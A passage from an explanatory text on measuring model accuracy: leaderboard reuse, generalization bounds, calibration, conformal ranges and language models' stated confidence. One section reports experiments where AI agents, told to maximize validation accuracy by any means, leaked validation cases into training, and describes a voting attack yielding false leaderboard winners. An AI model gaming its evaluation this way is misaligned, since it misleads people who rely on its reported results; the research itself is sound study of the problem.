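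The ranking also stayed almost the same when everyone tuned on the test set. On two of the language tests, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, but the winner never changed. If only some developers tune on the test set, however, the order can change. On MRPC, the second-place model scored 85.96% after proper tuning, against 86.23% for the leader. With tuning on the test set it scored 87.13%, which would have put it ahead of the properly tuned leader.

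The experiment covers one search with 30 random settings, each chosen without regard to earlier scores. It therefore resembles the fixed list at the start and leaves out most of what makes feedback dangerous. Fregonara and colleagues note that smarter searches might produce larger gains, and that they didn't measure the cumulative effect of many groups using the same test for years.

The experiments by Bertran and colleagues, published in June 2026, do involve feedback. The researchers asked AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) to improve models on eight data sets. An agent could try up to several hundred versions and saw a validation score after each one. The researchers also measured every improved model on held-back data that the agent never saw, and the two scores stayed close throughout.

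They then tested whether this was because a successful approach consists of a few general choices that hardly depend on the validation cases. If so, a very short description should be enough to repeat it. A second agent condensed each improved version into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only this note and the training data, and in 38 of 41 cases it matched the original model's validation score to within 5%. Without a note, it did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt.

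Limiting the first agent to the one-bit replies from the validation set described above made little difference either. On all eight tasks, its models did as well on held-back data as with full scores, or slightly better. The precise digits of a score, which the voting attack exploits, apparently weren't much use for finding good models.

The agents could still overfit. In a further experiment, the researchers told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation cases directly. For several tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-back data. Notes of 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64.

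Many of these agents had added validation cases to their training data, which is leakage, so we can't tell from the experiment what an equally determined agent could do with scores alone. The agents may also have seen some of the public data sets during their own training. Bertran and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this explains the results, but suggest settling the question with data collected after the agents were trained.

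### Tests with many scores

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests with a single score. Language models usually get separate scores for skills such as mathematics, reasoning and translation, and users care about different combinations of them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) showed that this can remove much of the protection that the Ladder depends on.

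With a single score, the leaderboard reveals information only when a model sets a new record. With several scores, many models can each be the best by some measure. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The first is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who weights both equally, and the third for someone who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard that serves all these users has to reveal something about all three models.

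Allouah and Duchi consider a leaderboard that must correctly estimate the lowest error so far under any weighting of several criteria, however developers use its feedback. For a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, it grows with $\sqrt k$. For 10,000 submissions, $\ln k$ is about 9 and $\sqrt k$ is 100, and for a million they are about 14 and 1,000. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how fast each requirement grows. Publishing only the name of an approximate winner doesn't avoid the $\sqrt k$ requirement.

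They also attacked four real collections of language-model results, using a variant of the voting attack. They chose two language models with complementary strengths and created thousands of random rules for deciding which model should answer each question. They then combined rules by taking a majority vote among those that the feedback favoured. One kind of feedback revealed a rule's overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a rule's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. A false winner is a combined rule that came first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones.

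| Collection | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and the researchers repeated it 250 times on each. The combined rule never came first on the held-back questions.

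A single score was clearly safer, but 49% is still a high rate. In these trials any new record counted, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell from 56% to 8% with a single score, and from 93% to 67% with task scores. A larger margin makes false progress less likely, but it also hides real improvements too small to pass it.

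Nobody yet knows how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A deliberate attack proves that the feedback contains enough information to mislead, but the studies of ordinary use mostly involved single scores or one search at a time. Tests with many scores may also be protected because real models are similar to one another. But companies now have strong commercial reasons to come first, and an AI agent can make far more attempts than a person. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking on fresh cases whether the gains persist.

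That is hard to do for a public test that thousands of people use, but our lender can do it. It can record every model it tests on the 2,000 loans, along with the score and what it changed as a result. Once the lender has chosen a model, it can test that model on loans that reached the end of their term too recently to have influenced any of those choices. If the error is again close to 8%, reusing the old loans probably did little harm. If it is closer to 9.5%, the lender may have picked a lucky model, or borrowers may have changed.

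## Guarantees computed from the training data alone

The lender can't use the loans it holds back for testing to fit its model, and those loans become less informative the more often it consults them. A guarantee computed from the 8,000 fitted loans alone would avoid both problems. Training error isn't enough by itself, because a table that looks up each loan's outcome by application number has zero training error but can't predict the outcomes of new loans. Training error can provide a guarantee when combined with a measure of how many different models the learning algorithm could choose from.

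This combination is called a generalization bound. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as an upper limit on the true error that holds with high probability:

$$P\big(R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The term $\varepsilon$ grows as the set of available models gets richer and shrinks as the number of cases rises. The probability refers to the method, as it does for the 95% range from a test. With $\delta=0.05$, at most 5% of training sets would give a limit below the model's true error.

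### Paying for every bit

Suppose the lender lists all the models it might use before looking at any outcomes, and gives each one a code of $C$ bits. The list then has at most $2^C$ models. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound puts the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by $t$ or more at $e^{-2mt^2}$ or less, where $m$ is the number of loans. As with the fifty tested models earlier, covering the whole list multiplies this chance by at most the number of models, $2^C$. Setting $2^Ce^{-2mt^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

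$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability $1-\delta$, this holds for every model on the list at once, so it holds for the one the algorithm picks, however long the algorithm searched.

Hoeffding's bound is wasteful when errors are rare. For right-or-wrong losses, a sharper version of the same argument limits the true error $R$ through

$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{R}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R}\le\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

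With 8,000 loans and $\delta=0.05$, the two formulas give:

| Bits | What they could describe | Largest gap (first formula) | Limit on true error if training error is 6% (sharper formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A rule chosen before seeing the loans | 1.4 points | 6.7% |
| 32 | One number in ordinary precision | 4.0 | 8.1% |
| 100 | 20 weights with 32 possible values each | 6.7 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 such weights | 20.9 | 20.9% |
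| 32 million | A million 32-bit weights | over 3,700 | practically 100% |

A scorecard with 20 coarse weights would have a guaranteed error just below the 10% error of predicting that nobody defaults. A network with a million weights gets no useful guarantee, although it may predict better than the scorecard.

Codes can have different lengths, provided no code is the beginning of another. The values of $2^{-C}$ then add up to at most 1, so the lender can give each model a share $2^{-C}$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, and models with shorter codes get tighter limits. The lender must choose the codes before it sees the outcomes, because an analyst who designed them afterwards could give her favourite model a one-bit code, which would make the guarantee invalid.

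### VC dimension

If weights can take any value, there are infinitely many models, so counting codes does not work. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that one can instead count the different ways the models can label the cases. Two scorecards that flag the same loans have the same training error, so they count as one.

The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that flag applicants whose debts exceed some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can label a single applicant either way, but with two applicants, no threshold flags the one with smaller debts and passes the one with larger debts. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 features with a threshold have VC dimension 21. The one-parameter curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, mentioned earlier, have infinite capacity in the sense that their VC dimension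 is infinite.

A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ cases in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways once $m$ is at least $d$. With 20 features and 8,000 loans, this is about $2^{210}$, out of $2^{8000}$ conceivable labelings. A standard form of the bound is

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(em/d)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

In the first term, the logarithm of the number of labelings replaces the $C\ln2$ of the earlier formula. The term is also larger by a constant factor, because the possible labelings depend on which loans the lender drew, which complicates the proof.

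For the 20-feature rules, the gap could be as large as 20 points, and the lender would need about 310,000 loans to bring that limit down to 4 points. The formula has to hold for the least favourable population, and most real populations are more favourable. For large neural networks, it usually gives no useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels on their whole training set, and a class that can fit every labeling of its training cases has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of cases. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous (a vacuous bound guarantees nothing better than guessing).

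### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the list with two probability distributions over models. The analyst fixes the prior $P$ before seeing the data, and chooses the posterior $Q$ afterwards. Bazinet and colleagues give this version:

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}R(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

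The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, is the average of $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ over models drawn from $Q$. It measures how far $Q$, which the analyst chooses after seeing the data, is from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model whose prior probability was $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C\ln2$, and the result is the first formula with a slightly larger constant.

Spreading $Q$ out tightens the bound. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to $2^{100}$ models, and $2^{40}$ of them do about equally well on the loans. Spreading $Q$ evenly over those reduces the divergence from $100\ln 2$ to $60\ln 2$, and the largest gap falls from 7.0 to 5.6 points, because $Q$ no longer has to specify details of the weights that hardly affect the predictions. However, the guarantee then applies to the average error of models drawn at random from $Q$, whereas a lender normally uses one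 fixed model.

A good prior can help even when the final choice is a single model. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) looked for instructions that make a language model recognize hate speech. Their prior for each instruction was the probability that a language model would produce it when told the task. Under this prior, "Is this hate speech?" took about 25 bits to encode, while a long definition tuned for accuracy took about 120. The short instruction also made fewer errors on test data (11% against 14%). But they had at most 160 labelled examples per instruction, so even their best bound was far above the measured error.

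### Compressed language models

These formulas may still be useful for a language model, despite its billions of weights, if a company adapts an existing model to a task. The original weights were fixed before the company looked at the new data, so they add no bits to the description, and only the change has to be described.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to bound the accuracy of a model with four billion weights, trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a "teacher" with an ordinary adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's weights, but the teacher's description was far too long to give a useful bound. They then trained a "student" with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate the teacher, rounded each number to one of five values, and compressed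 the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bound counts only the length of the student's description, so the teacher could be as complicated as they liked.

The student for mathematics took 7,726 bits, so with 456,285 problems the first formula allows a gap of 7.7 points. Allowances for randomness in the model's answers and for scoring it on only 4,096 of the problems bring the total to about 11 points. For database queries, with more than 2.5 million problems, the total is about 6 points. Across mathematics, database queries, programming and general knowledge, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

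The guarantee applies only to the students, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. It also covers only new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. For a different population, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from that population, and their formula no longer includes the description length, so the method becomes an ordinary test on held-back data.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) published bounds for language model judges that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They compressed even further. In the smallest version of one judge, they adjusted one number in each of 32 layers and stored each number in 2 bits, which took 64 bits. Each layer also needed a 16-bit scale to turn the stored value back into a weight, which added 512 bits. Sharing one scale among all the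 layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80.

Their results for five judges, with 95% confidence, were:

| Collection | Training cases | Measured error, ordinary adapter at its best setting | Measured error, compressed adapter | Guaranteed limit, compressed adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
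| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the limit is within about 2 points of the measured error. The ordinary adapters got no useful guarantee on any collection because their descriptions were too long, taking between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails. But they were more accurate in every comparison, so anyone who insisted on this kind of guarantee would get a less accurate judge.

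The guarantee assumes that the model being judged, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. It also assumes that the judge's original weights do not depend on the cases used for the bound. The four collections are public, so the original models may have trained on them, and Lamb and colleagues write only that they know of no sign of this. If the models did train on them, the bound would have the same leakage problem as a contaminated test.

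Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an uncompressed model by training a simpler model that has a good bound and measuring how often the two disagree on new cases, whose outcomes needn't be known. The complicated model can be wrong only where the simple one is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the simple model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the 100-bit scorecard has a limit of 9.7% and a network disagrees with it on 3% of cases, the network's limit is 12.7%, plus an allowance for sampling. The lender has 15,000 applications without outcomes, but it refused those applicants, so they come from a different population. Because disagreement can only raise the limit, this method can't show that the network is better than the scorecard.

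### Why no bound is tight everywhere

A valid bound can still be much too pessimistic. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* whether any bound could stay close to the true error for every algorithm and every population. They studied the overparameterized setting, where the data are too few to determine the right model.

Imagine 16,000 possible loan files, all equally common, and a class of models that can label them in every possible way. The training data cover 8,000 of them. Now compare two situations:

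- The algorithm always returns one particular model if that model fits the training data, and the model happens to be exactly right. Its true error is 0.
- The algorithm picks at random among all the models that fit the training data. Its model is right on the 8,000 files it has seen and on about half of the others, so its true error is about 25%.

In both situations, someone calculating a bound sees 8,000 labelled files and a model that fits them perfectly, and can't tell from these which situation they are in. Any single estimate of the error is therefore wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an estimate comes closer than this at least half the time in the first situation, it can do so at most about half the time in the second.

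Knowing the algorithm would distinguish these two situations, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns well on a rich enough set of populations, there are other populations on which no bound for it is tight. The data may look as if they came from a population the algorithm handles well when they came from another. In one family of problems with 11 possible answers, any estimate of the true error is off by about 45 percentage points in more than 40% of cases, even with complete knowledge of the algorithm.

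Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found a more specific failure in 2019. Many bounds, including VC bounds, rely on uniform convergence, meaning that the gap is small for all the models in some set at once. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, reports overparameterized examples where every bound of this kind is vacuous, even when the set contains only the models that the algorithm actually returns on typical data.

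One of these examples is a linear model with one informative direction and many noisy ones. The trained model predicts new cases well, but its weights contain traces of the noise in its training data. Reversing the noise in every training case and leaving the rest alone gives another typical data set. The model's error on this data set is close to 100%, although its true error is close to 0. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this pairing of model and data set too, so it allows a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two errors.

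These results are consistent with the bounds for compressed language models. Those bounds hold for any adapter but are tight only for adapters with short descriptions, and an adapter with a few thousand coarse numbers fitted to hundreds of thousands of problems is not overparameterized. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. They recommend that researchers specify which populations or algorithms a proposed bound is meant for.

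### No free lunch, and Hume's problem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 seems to rule out any general reason to trust a learning algorithm. A simple version has four premises:

1. There is a finite number of possible files, each with one outcome, repaid or defaulted.
2. All assignments of outcomes to files are equally likely.
3. The algorithm sees only the outcomes in its training data.
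4. Only its errors on files outside the training data count.

Every algorithm therefore has an average error of 50%. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, which make eight possible files, and the lender has seen five of them. The outcomes of the other three files have eight equally likely combinations. Whatever the algorithm predicts for one of these files, it is wrong in four of the eight combinations. An algorithm that picks the model with the worst cross-validation score has the same average error as one that picks the model with the best.

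The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second premise. If every assignment is equally likely, the outcomes are independent coin tosses, so the premise already assumes that past loans contain no information about new ones.

One could defend this assumption by saying that we have no right to make any other. This is close to the problem of induction that David Hume raised in the 18th century. To infer the unobserved from the observed, we have to suppose that they resemble each other. We can't prove this by logic, since a world that changes tomorrow involves no contradiction. We can't prove it from experience either, because if we argue that the resemblance will continue since it has held so far, we assume what we need to prove.

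Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald responded to the theorem in 2021. They point out that most learning algorithms need both data and a class of models that someone supplies. Learning theory can then justify the algorithm relative to that class. If the class has a finite VC dimension and there are enough cases, the model with the lowest training error will probably do almost as well as the best model in the class, for every population. This holds even if no model in the class is good. The lender still needs a reason to think that scorecards suit loans, but can find one by studying lending, without a general proof that nature is uniform.

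The formula for the scorecard remains valid even when loan outcomes are coin tosses. In that case, with 95% probability, none of the $2^{100}$ scorecards would have a training error below 43% on 8,000 loans, and the lender would see that it had learned nothing. If the best scorecard has a training error of 6%, the lender has good evidence that the outcomes aren't coin tosses. Part of Hume's problem remains, because the calculation assumes that new loans come from the same population as the old ones.

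### A bound or a test set

The same formula with $C=0$ gives the limit from a test set, because the model was fixed before anyone ran it on the held-back cases and is therefore the only model on the list. If the 20-weight scorecard were also wrong on 6% of the 2,000 held-back loans, its limit would be 7.4%, compared with 9.7% from the 8,000 training loans.

More generally, suppose the lender could either fit a model to all its data and use a bound, or hold back a share $s$ for testing. If the measured error is the same, the two limits are equal when

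$$C=\log_2(1/\delta)\left(\frac1s-1\right)$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and a fifth of the data held back, a bound based on the training data is better than one based on the held-back data only for models that can be described in fewer than 17 bits. With one percent held back, the threshold is 428 bits. Few useful models have descriptions that short.

Experiments by Lamb and colleagues support this. On the two smallest collections, a test set gave a tighter limit than the bound computed from the training data once it contained about 10% of the cases, and on Aegis about 1% was enough. With smaller test sets the bound was tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida. On BeaverTails the two limits were always within 3 points of each other.

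Zhu and colleagues needed a bound even less. Each of their training runs used at most 12,800 problems (200 steps of up to 64), while the smallest of their four collections contained 438,908. By Hoeffding's formula, a test on 4,096 of the unused problems would have limited the gap to 1.9 points, and it would also have worked for the more accurate teacher. They did show that such a guarantee is possible at this scale without a test set.

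A bound is useful when labelled cases are so scarce that setting aside even a tenth of them would noticeably harm the model. It is also useful when people will reuse the same data many times, because it already covers every model they could arrive at. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap for a method that learns only from yes-or-no comparisons between models, using the number of possible answer sequences instead of the number of parameters, much as with the one-bit replies described earlier. With 8,000 cases, the formula allows 52 comparisons while keeping the gap within 5 points with 95% confidence.

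Gastpar and colleagues add that a test set gives little insight into why an algorithm works, while a good bound can guide the design of new ones. A bound can also help with planning. Before granting any loans, a new lender could calculate that a 100-bit scorecard needs about 22,600 completed loans to keep the gap within 4 points. It would probably need fewer, since the formula allows for every possible population, but it can't get any figure from a test set until it has loans to test on.

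## Stating how uncertain a single prediction is

Test scores and generalization bounds both describe an average over many cases. A loan officer can't tell from the lender's 8% error rate how likely the prediction for the next applicant is to be wrong. The bolder model from the earlier example, which has that error rate, flagged 200 of the 2,000 held-back loans as future defaults and was wrong about 80 of them, or 40%. It was also wrong about 80 of the 1,800 loans it didn't flag, or 4.4%. Its predictions of default are therefore nine times as likely to be wrong as its predictions of repayment.

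### Calibration

Many models calculate a loan's probability of default and flag the loan if that probability exceeds 50%. One outcome isn't enough to check a stated probability, because a borrower with a 40% chance of defaulting either defaults or repays. But out of 200 loans with a stated probability of 40%, about 80 should default. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

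For simplicity, let the bolder model give only four different probabilities:

| Stated probability of default | Held-back loans | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 24 | 12 | 1% |
| 12% | 400 | 48 | 24 | 6% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 44 | 22% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 120 | 60% |

The model predicted 312 defaults and there were 200, so it is badly calibrated. It still ranks borrowers well, with a C-statistic of 0.90. The C-statistic, also called AUC or AUROC, is the usual measure of ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher stated probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every applicant a 10% chance of default would be calibrated, but its C-statistic would be 0.5 and it couldn't help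 anyone choose between applicants.

The lender can correct the probabilities without changing the model. A common method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to held-back loans:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ the corrected one. With $a=-0.9$ and $b=0.95$, the four probabilities become 1%, 6%, 22% and 60%. This correction is called recalibration. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the borrowers stays the same, and so does the C-statistic. To check the corrected probabilities, the lender needs loans that were not used in the correction.

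The error rate doesn't show the problem or the improvement, because all four groups stay on the same side of 50% and the model makes 160 errors before and after. Recalibration makes a difference when the lender uses another threshold. With the earlier costs of 10 for a missed default and 1 for refusing a good borrower, refusing is cheaper once the probability of default exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Using the uncorrected model, the lender would refuse the 400 applicants with a predicted probability of 12%. Of these, 376 would have repaid, so refusing them all costs 376, while lending to them all costs 240 for the 24 defaults. Recalibration reduces the total loss on the 2,000 loans from 732 to 596.

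Two medical studies from 2026 show the same combination of good ranking and poor calibration. The eFalls model estimates a person's risk of going to hospital because of a fall in the next 12 months. Its developers fitted it to the health records of people in Wales aged 65 or over. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (Chen, Marino and colleagues, 2026) applied it unchanged to 32,410 patients aged 18 to 65 at a mental health and learning disability trust in northern England. The C-statistic was 0.78, a little below the 0.82 from an earlier test in Bradford. But about 670 patients had falls, 60% more than the roughly 420 that the model predicted. In Bradford it had predicted more than twice as many falls as occurred. A hospital elsewhere would therefore need outcomes from its own patients to know whether to raise or lower the model's predictions.

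After Chen and colleagues recalibrated the model, the predicted and observed numbers of falls matched exactly. This kind of fit always reproduces the total number of events in the data it was fitted to, so the match is not evidence of how accurate the predictions will be for next year's patients. An overall correction can also leave groups with the wrong probabilities. Before recalibration, falls exceeded the predictions by 106% among women and 21% among men, so multiplying everyone's risk by 1.6 would leave it too low for women and too high for men.

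The other study, *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Joshi, Rani and colleagues, 2026), fitted a model to data from 13,260 US patients and tested it on 505 patients in China. The model ranked the Chinese patients at least as well as the American ones (0.78 against 0.74 on a version of the C-statistic for survival times). But it predicted that 22.9% of the Chinese patients would die within five years, while the observed figure was 10.5%. They were younger and had earlier-stage cancer than the American patients, but the model took age and stage into account, so those differences alone don't explain the gap.

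Someone who looked only at the ranking would have approved both models. Researchers often leave calibration unchecked. The review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* covered models already in clinical use and found that researchers had assessed calibration for only a third of them.

### Ranges from held-back errors

For a number, such as the amount of money lost on a loan, a natural way to state uncertainty is a range. Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, can put a range with a guarantee around the output of any model. To get a 90% range, the lender would:

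1. Fit a model that predicts the loss on a loan, using the 8,000 loans.
2. Take 999 of the held-back loans and calculate the absolute error for each, meaning the distance between the predicted and the actual loss.
3. Sort the 999 errors and take the 900th smallest, say $2,000.
4. For a new loan, report the predicted loss plus or minus $2,000.

If the model predicts a loss of $300, the range runs up to $2,300. Its lower end would be negative, so the lender can replace it with zero.

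The guarantee is that the range will contain the actual loss with a probability of at least 90%. The proof uses only the exchangeability of the 999 loans and the new one:

- The model was fixed before it saw any of these 1,000 loans, so their errors are exchangeable too.
- If we sort all 1,000 errors, the new loan's error is equally likely to be in any position from 1st to 1,000th. It is therefore among the 900 smallest with a probability of 900/1,000.
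- If it is, at least 100 of the other errors are as large or larger, so at most 899 of them are smaller. The 900th smallest of the other 999 is then at least as large as the new error, and the range contains the actual loss.

Without ties the probability is exactly 90%, and ties can only raise it. In general, with $n$ held-back cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, where

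$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than nine cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ for a 90% range, and only an unlimited range would satisfy the guarantee.

The bounds in the previous section became useless for models with long descriptions. The conformal guarantee, however, is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a straight line, because the held-back errors measure how bad the model is, and a bad model gets a wide range.

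The 90% is an average over all the sets of 999 loans the lender might have held back. With one set, the share of new loans whose losses fall inside their ranges will usually be between about 88% and 92%. If new borrowers come from a different population, the proof no longer applies.

### Coverage for groups and for single cases

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated ranges. The conformal guarantee applies to marginal coverage, which averages over all applicants. An applicant would prefer conditional coverage, meaning a 90% chance that the range contains the outcome for people with exactly her features.

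The two can differ a lot. If four-fifths of applicants are salaried and have 95% coverage, and the self-employed fifth have 70%, the overall figure is

$$0.8\times95\%+0.2\times70\%=90\%$$

The guarantee holds, yet the lender's ranges miss the losses of self-employed borrowers three times as often as it might expect.

The borrower with a predicted loss of $300 might have a 6% chance of a default that would cost $5,000. Her range of $0 to $2,300 would then have 94% coverage, because it contains her loss whenever she repays, but it would leave out the default that the lender is worried about. To give a range for the cost of a default, the lender could fit a separate model to the defaulted loans and set the half-width to the 181st smallest of its errors on the 200 held-back defaults.

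Exact conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for practically every possible set of features, whatever the population, its ranges must have infinite average length wherever the features vary continuously. If the lender records income to the cent, it may never have seen another applicant with an identical file, so its past loans can't rule out that people with this file behave quite unlike people with similar ones. A guarantee that covers every possible population has to allow for that. Coarse income bands avoid the problem for common files, because many past borrowers share them.

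One might settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of applicants. A crude way to achieve this is to use a 98% range for everyone. It misses at most 2% of applicants, so even if every miss fell in one group containing a fifth of applicants, that group's miss rate would be at most 10%. If the errors are normally distributed, a 98% range is 41% wider than a 90% one. To extend the 90% coverage to every group of at least 1% of applicants, the lender would need a 99.9% range, which is twice as wide as the 90% one. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, on average, if its guarantee has to cover every group of the given size in every population.

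The lender can give more useful guarantees if it names the groups in advance. Suppose 799 of the 999 held-back loans went to salaried borrowers and 200 to self-employed ones. The lender sorts the errors in each group separately and takes the 720th smallest for the salaried and the 181st smallest for the self-employed. The earlier proof then applies within each group, so each has at least 90% coverage. In the example, the ranges would become narrower for salaried applicants and wider for self-employed ones.

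When groups overlap, as "self-employed" and "under 30" do, Barber and colleagues calculate a slightly cautious half-width for each large enough group that the applicant belongs to, and use the widest. This works well only if the collection of groups has a low VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, compared with the number of held-back cases. Even groups that don't overlap can become too small. Dividing 999 loans into 100 equal groups leaves about ten in each, so the half-width is the largest error in the group. And if borrowers with seasonal incomes have poor coverage, these methods won't correct it unless somebody has defined them as a group.

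Researchers have since looked for compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several, including a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions. The lender would have to justify that assumption from its knowledge of lending.

### Language models' stated confidence

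Many users ask a language model how confident it is in an answer. They can get a number this way even if the company keeps the model's internal probabilities secret, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the number is correct.

Researchers often grade such numbers with the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of being right and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

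$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest at $p=q$, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 a set of 200 unpublished questions, three times each. Every question had four possible answers. Some required arithmetic or imagining how objects move, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

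A low Brier score can come from accurate answers as well as from good calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score even though its stated confidence was too low on all four kinds of question.

Other studies mostly found too much confidence, sometimes by a wide margin:

- *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that were right only 16–29% of the time on a set of ten-choice questions. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers.
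- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models answered questions about documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean documents and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
- For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked models who had written a given text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. The Claude models' stated confidence was lower than their accuracy.

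Recalibration can't help much with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol in the document test, because the model gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Correcting 98% to 82% would make the average confidence match the accuracy, but wouldn't show which answers to doubt.

Stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking cases. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. In August 2026 the model stated a probability for each, then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were faultily worded. Of the other 87, the model resolved nine, with proofs or counterexamples in the proof-checking language Lean.

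| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

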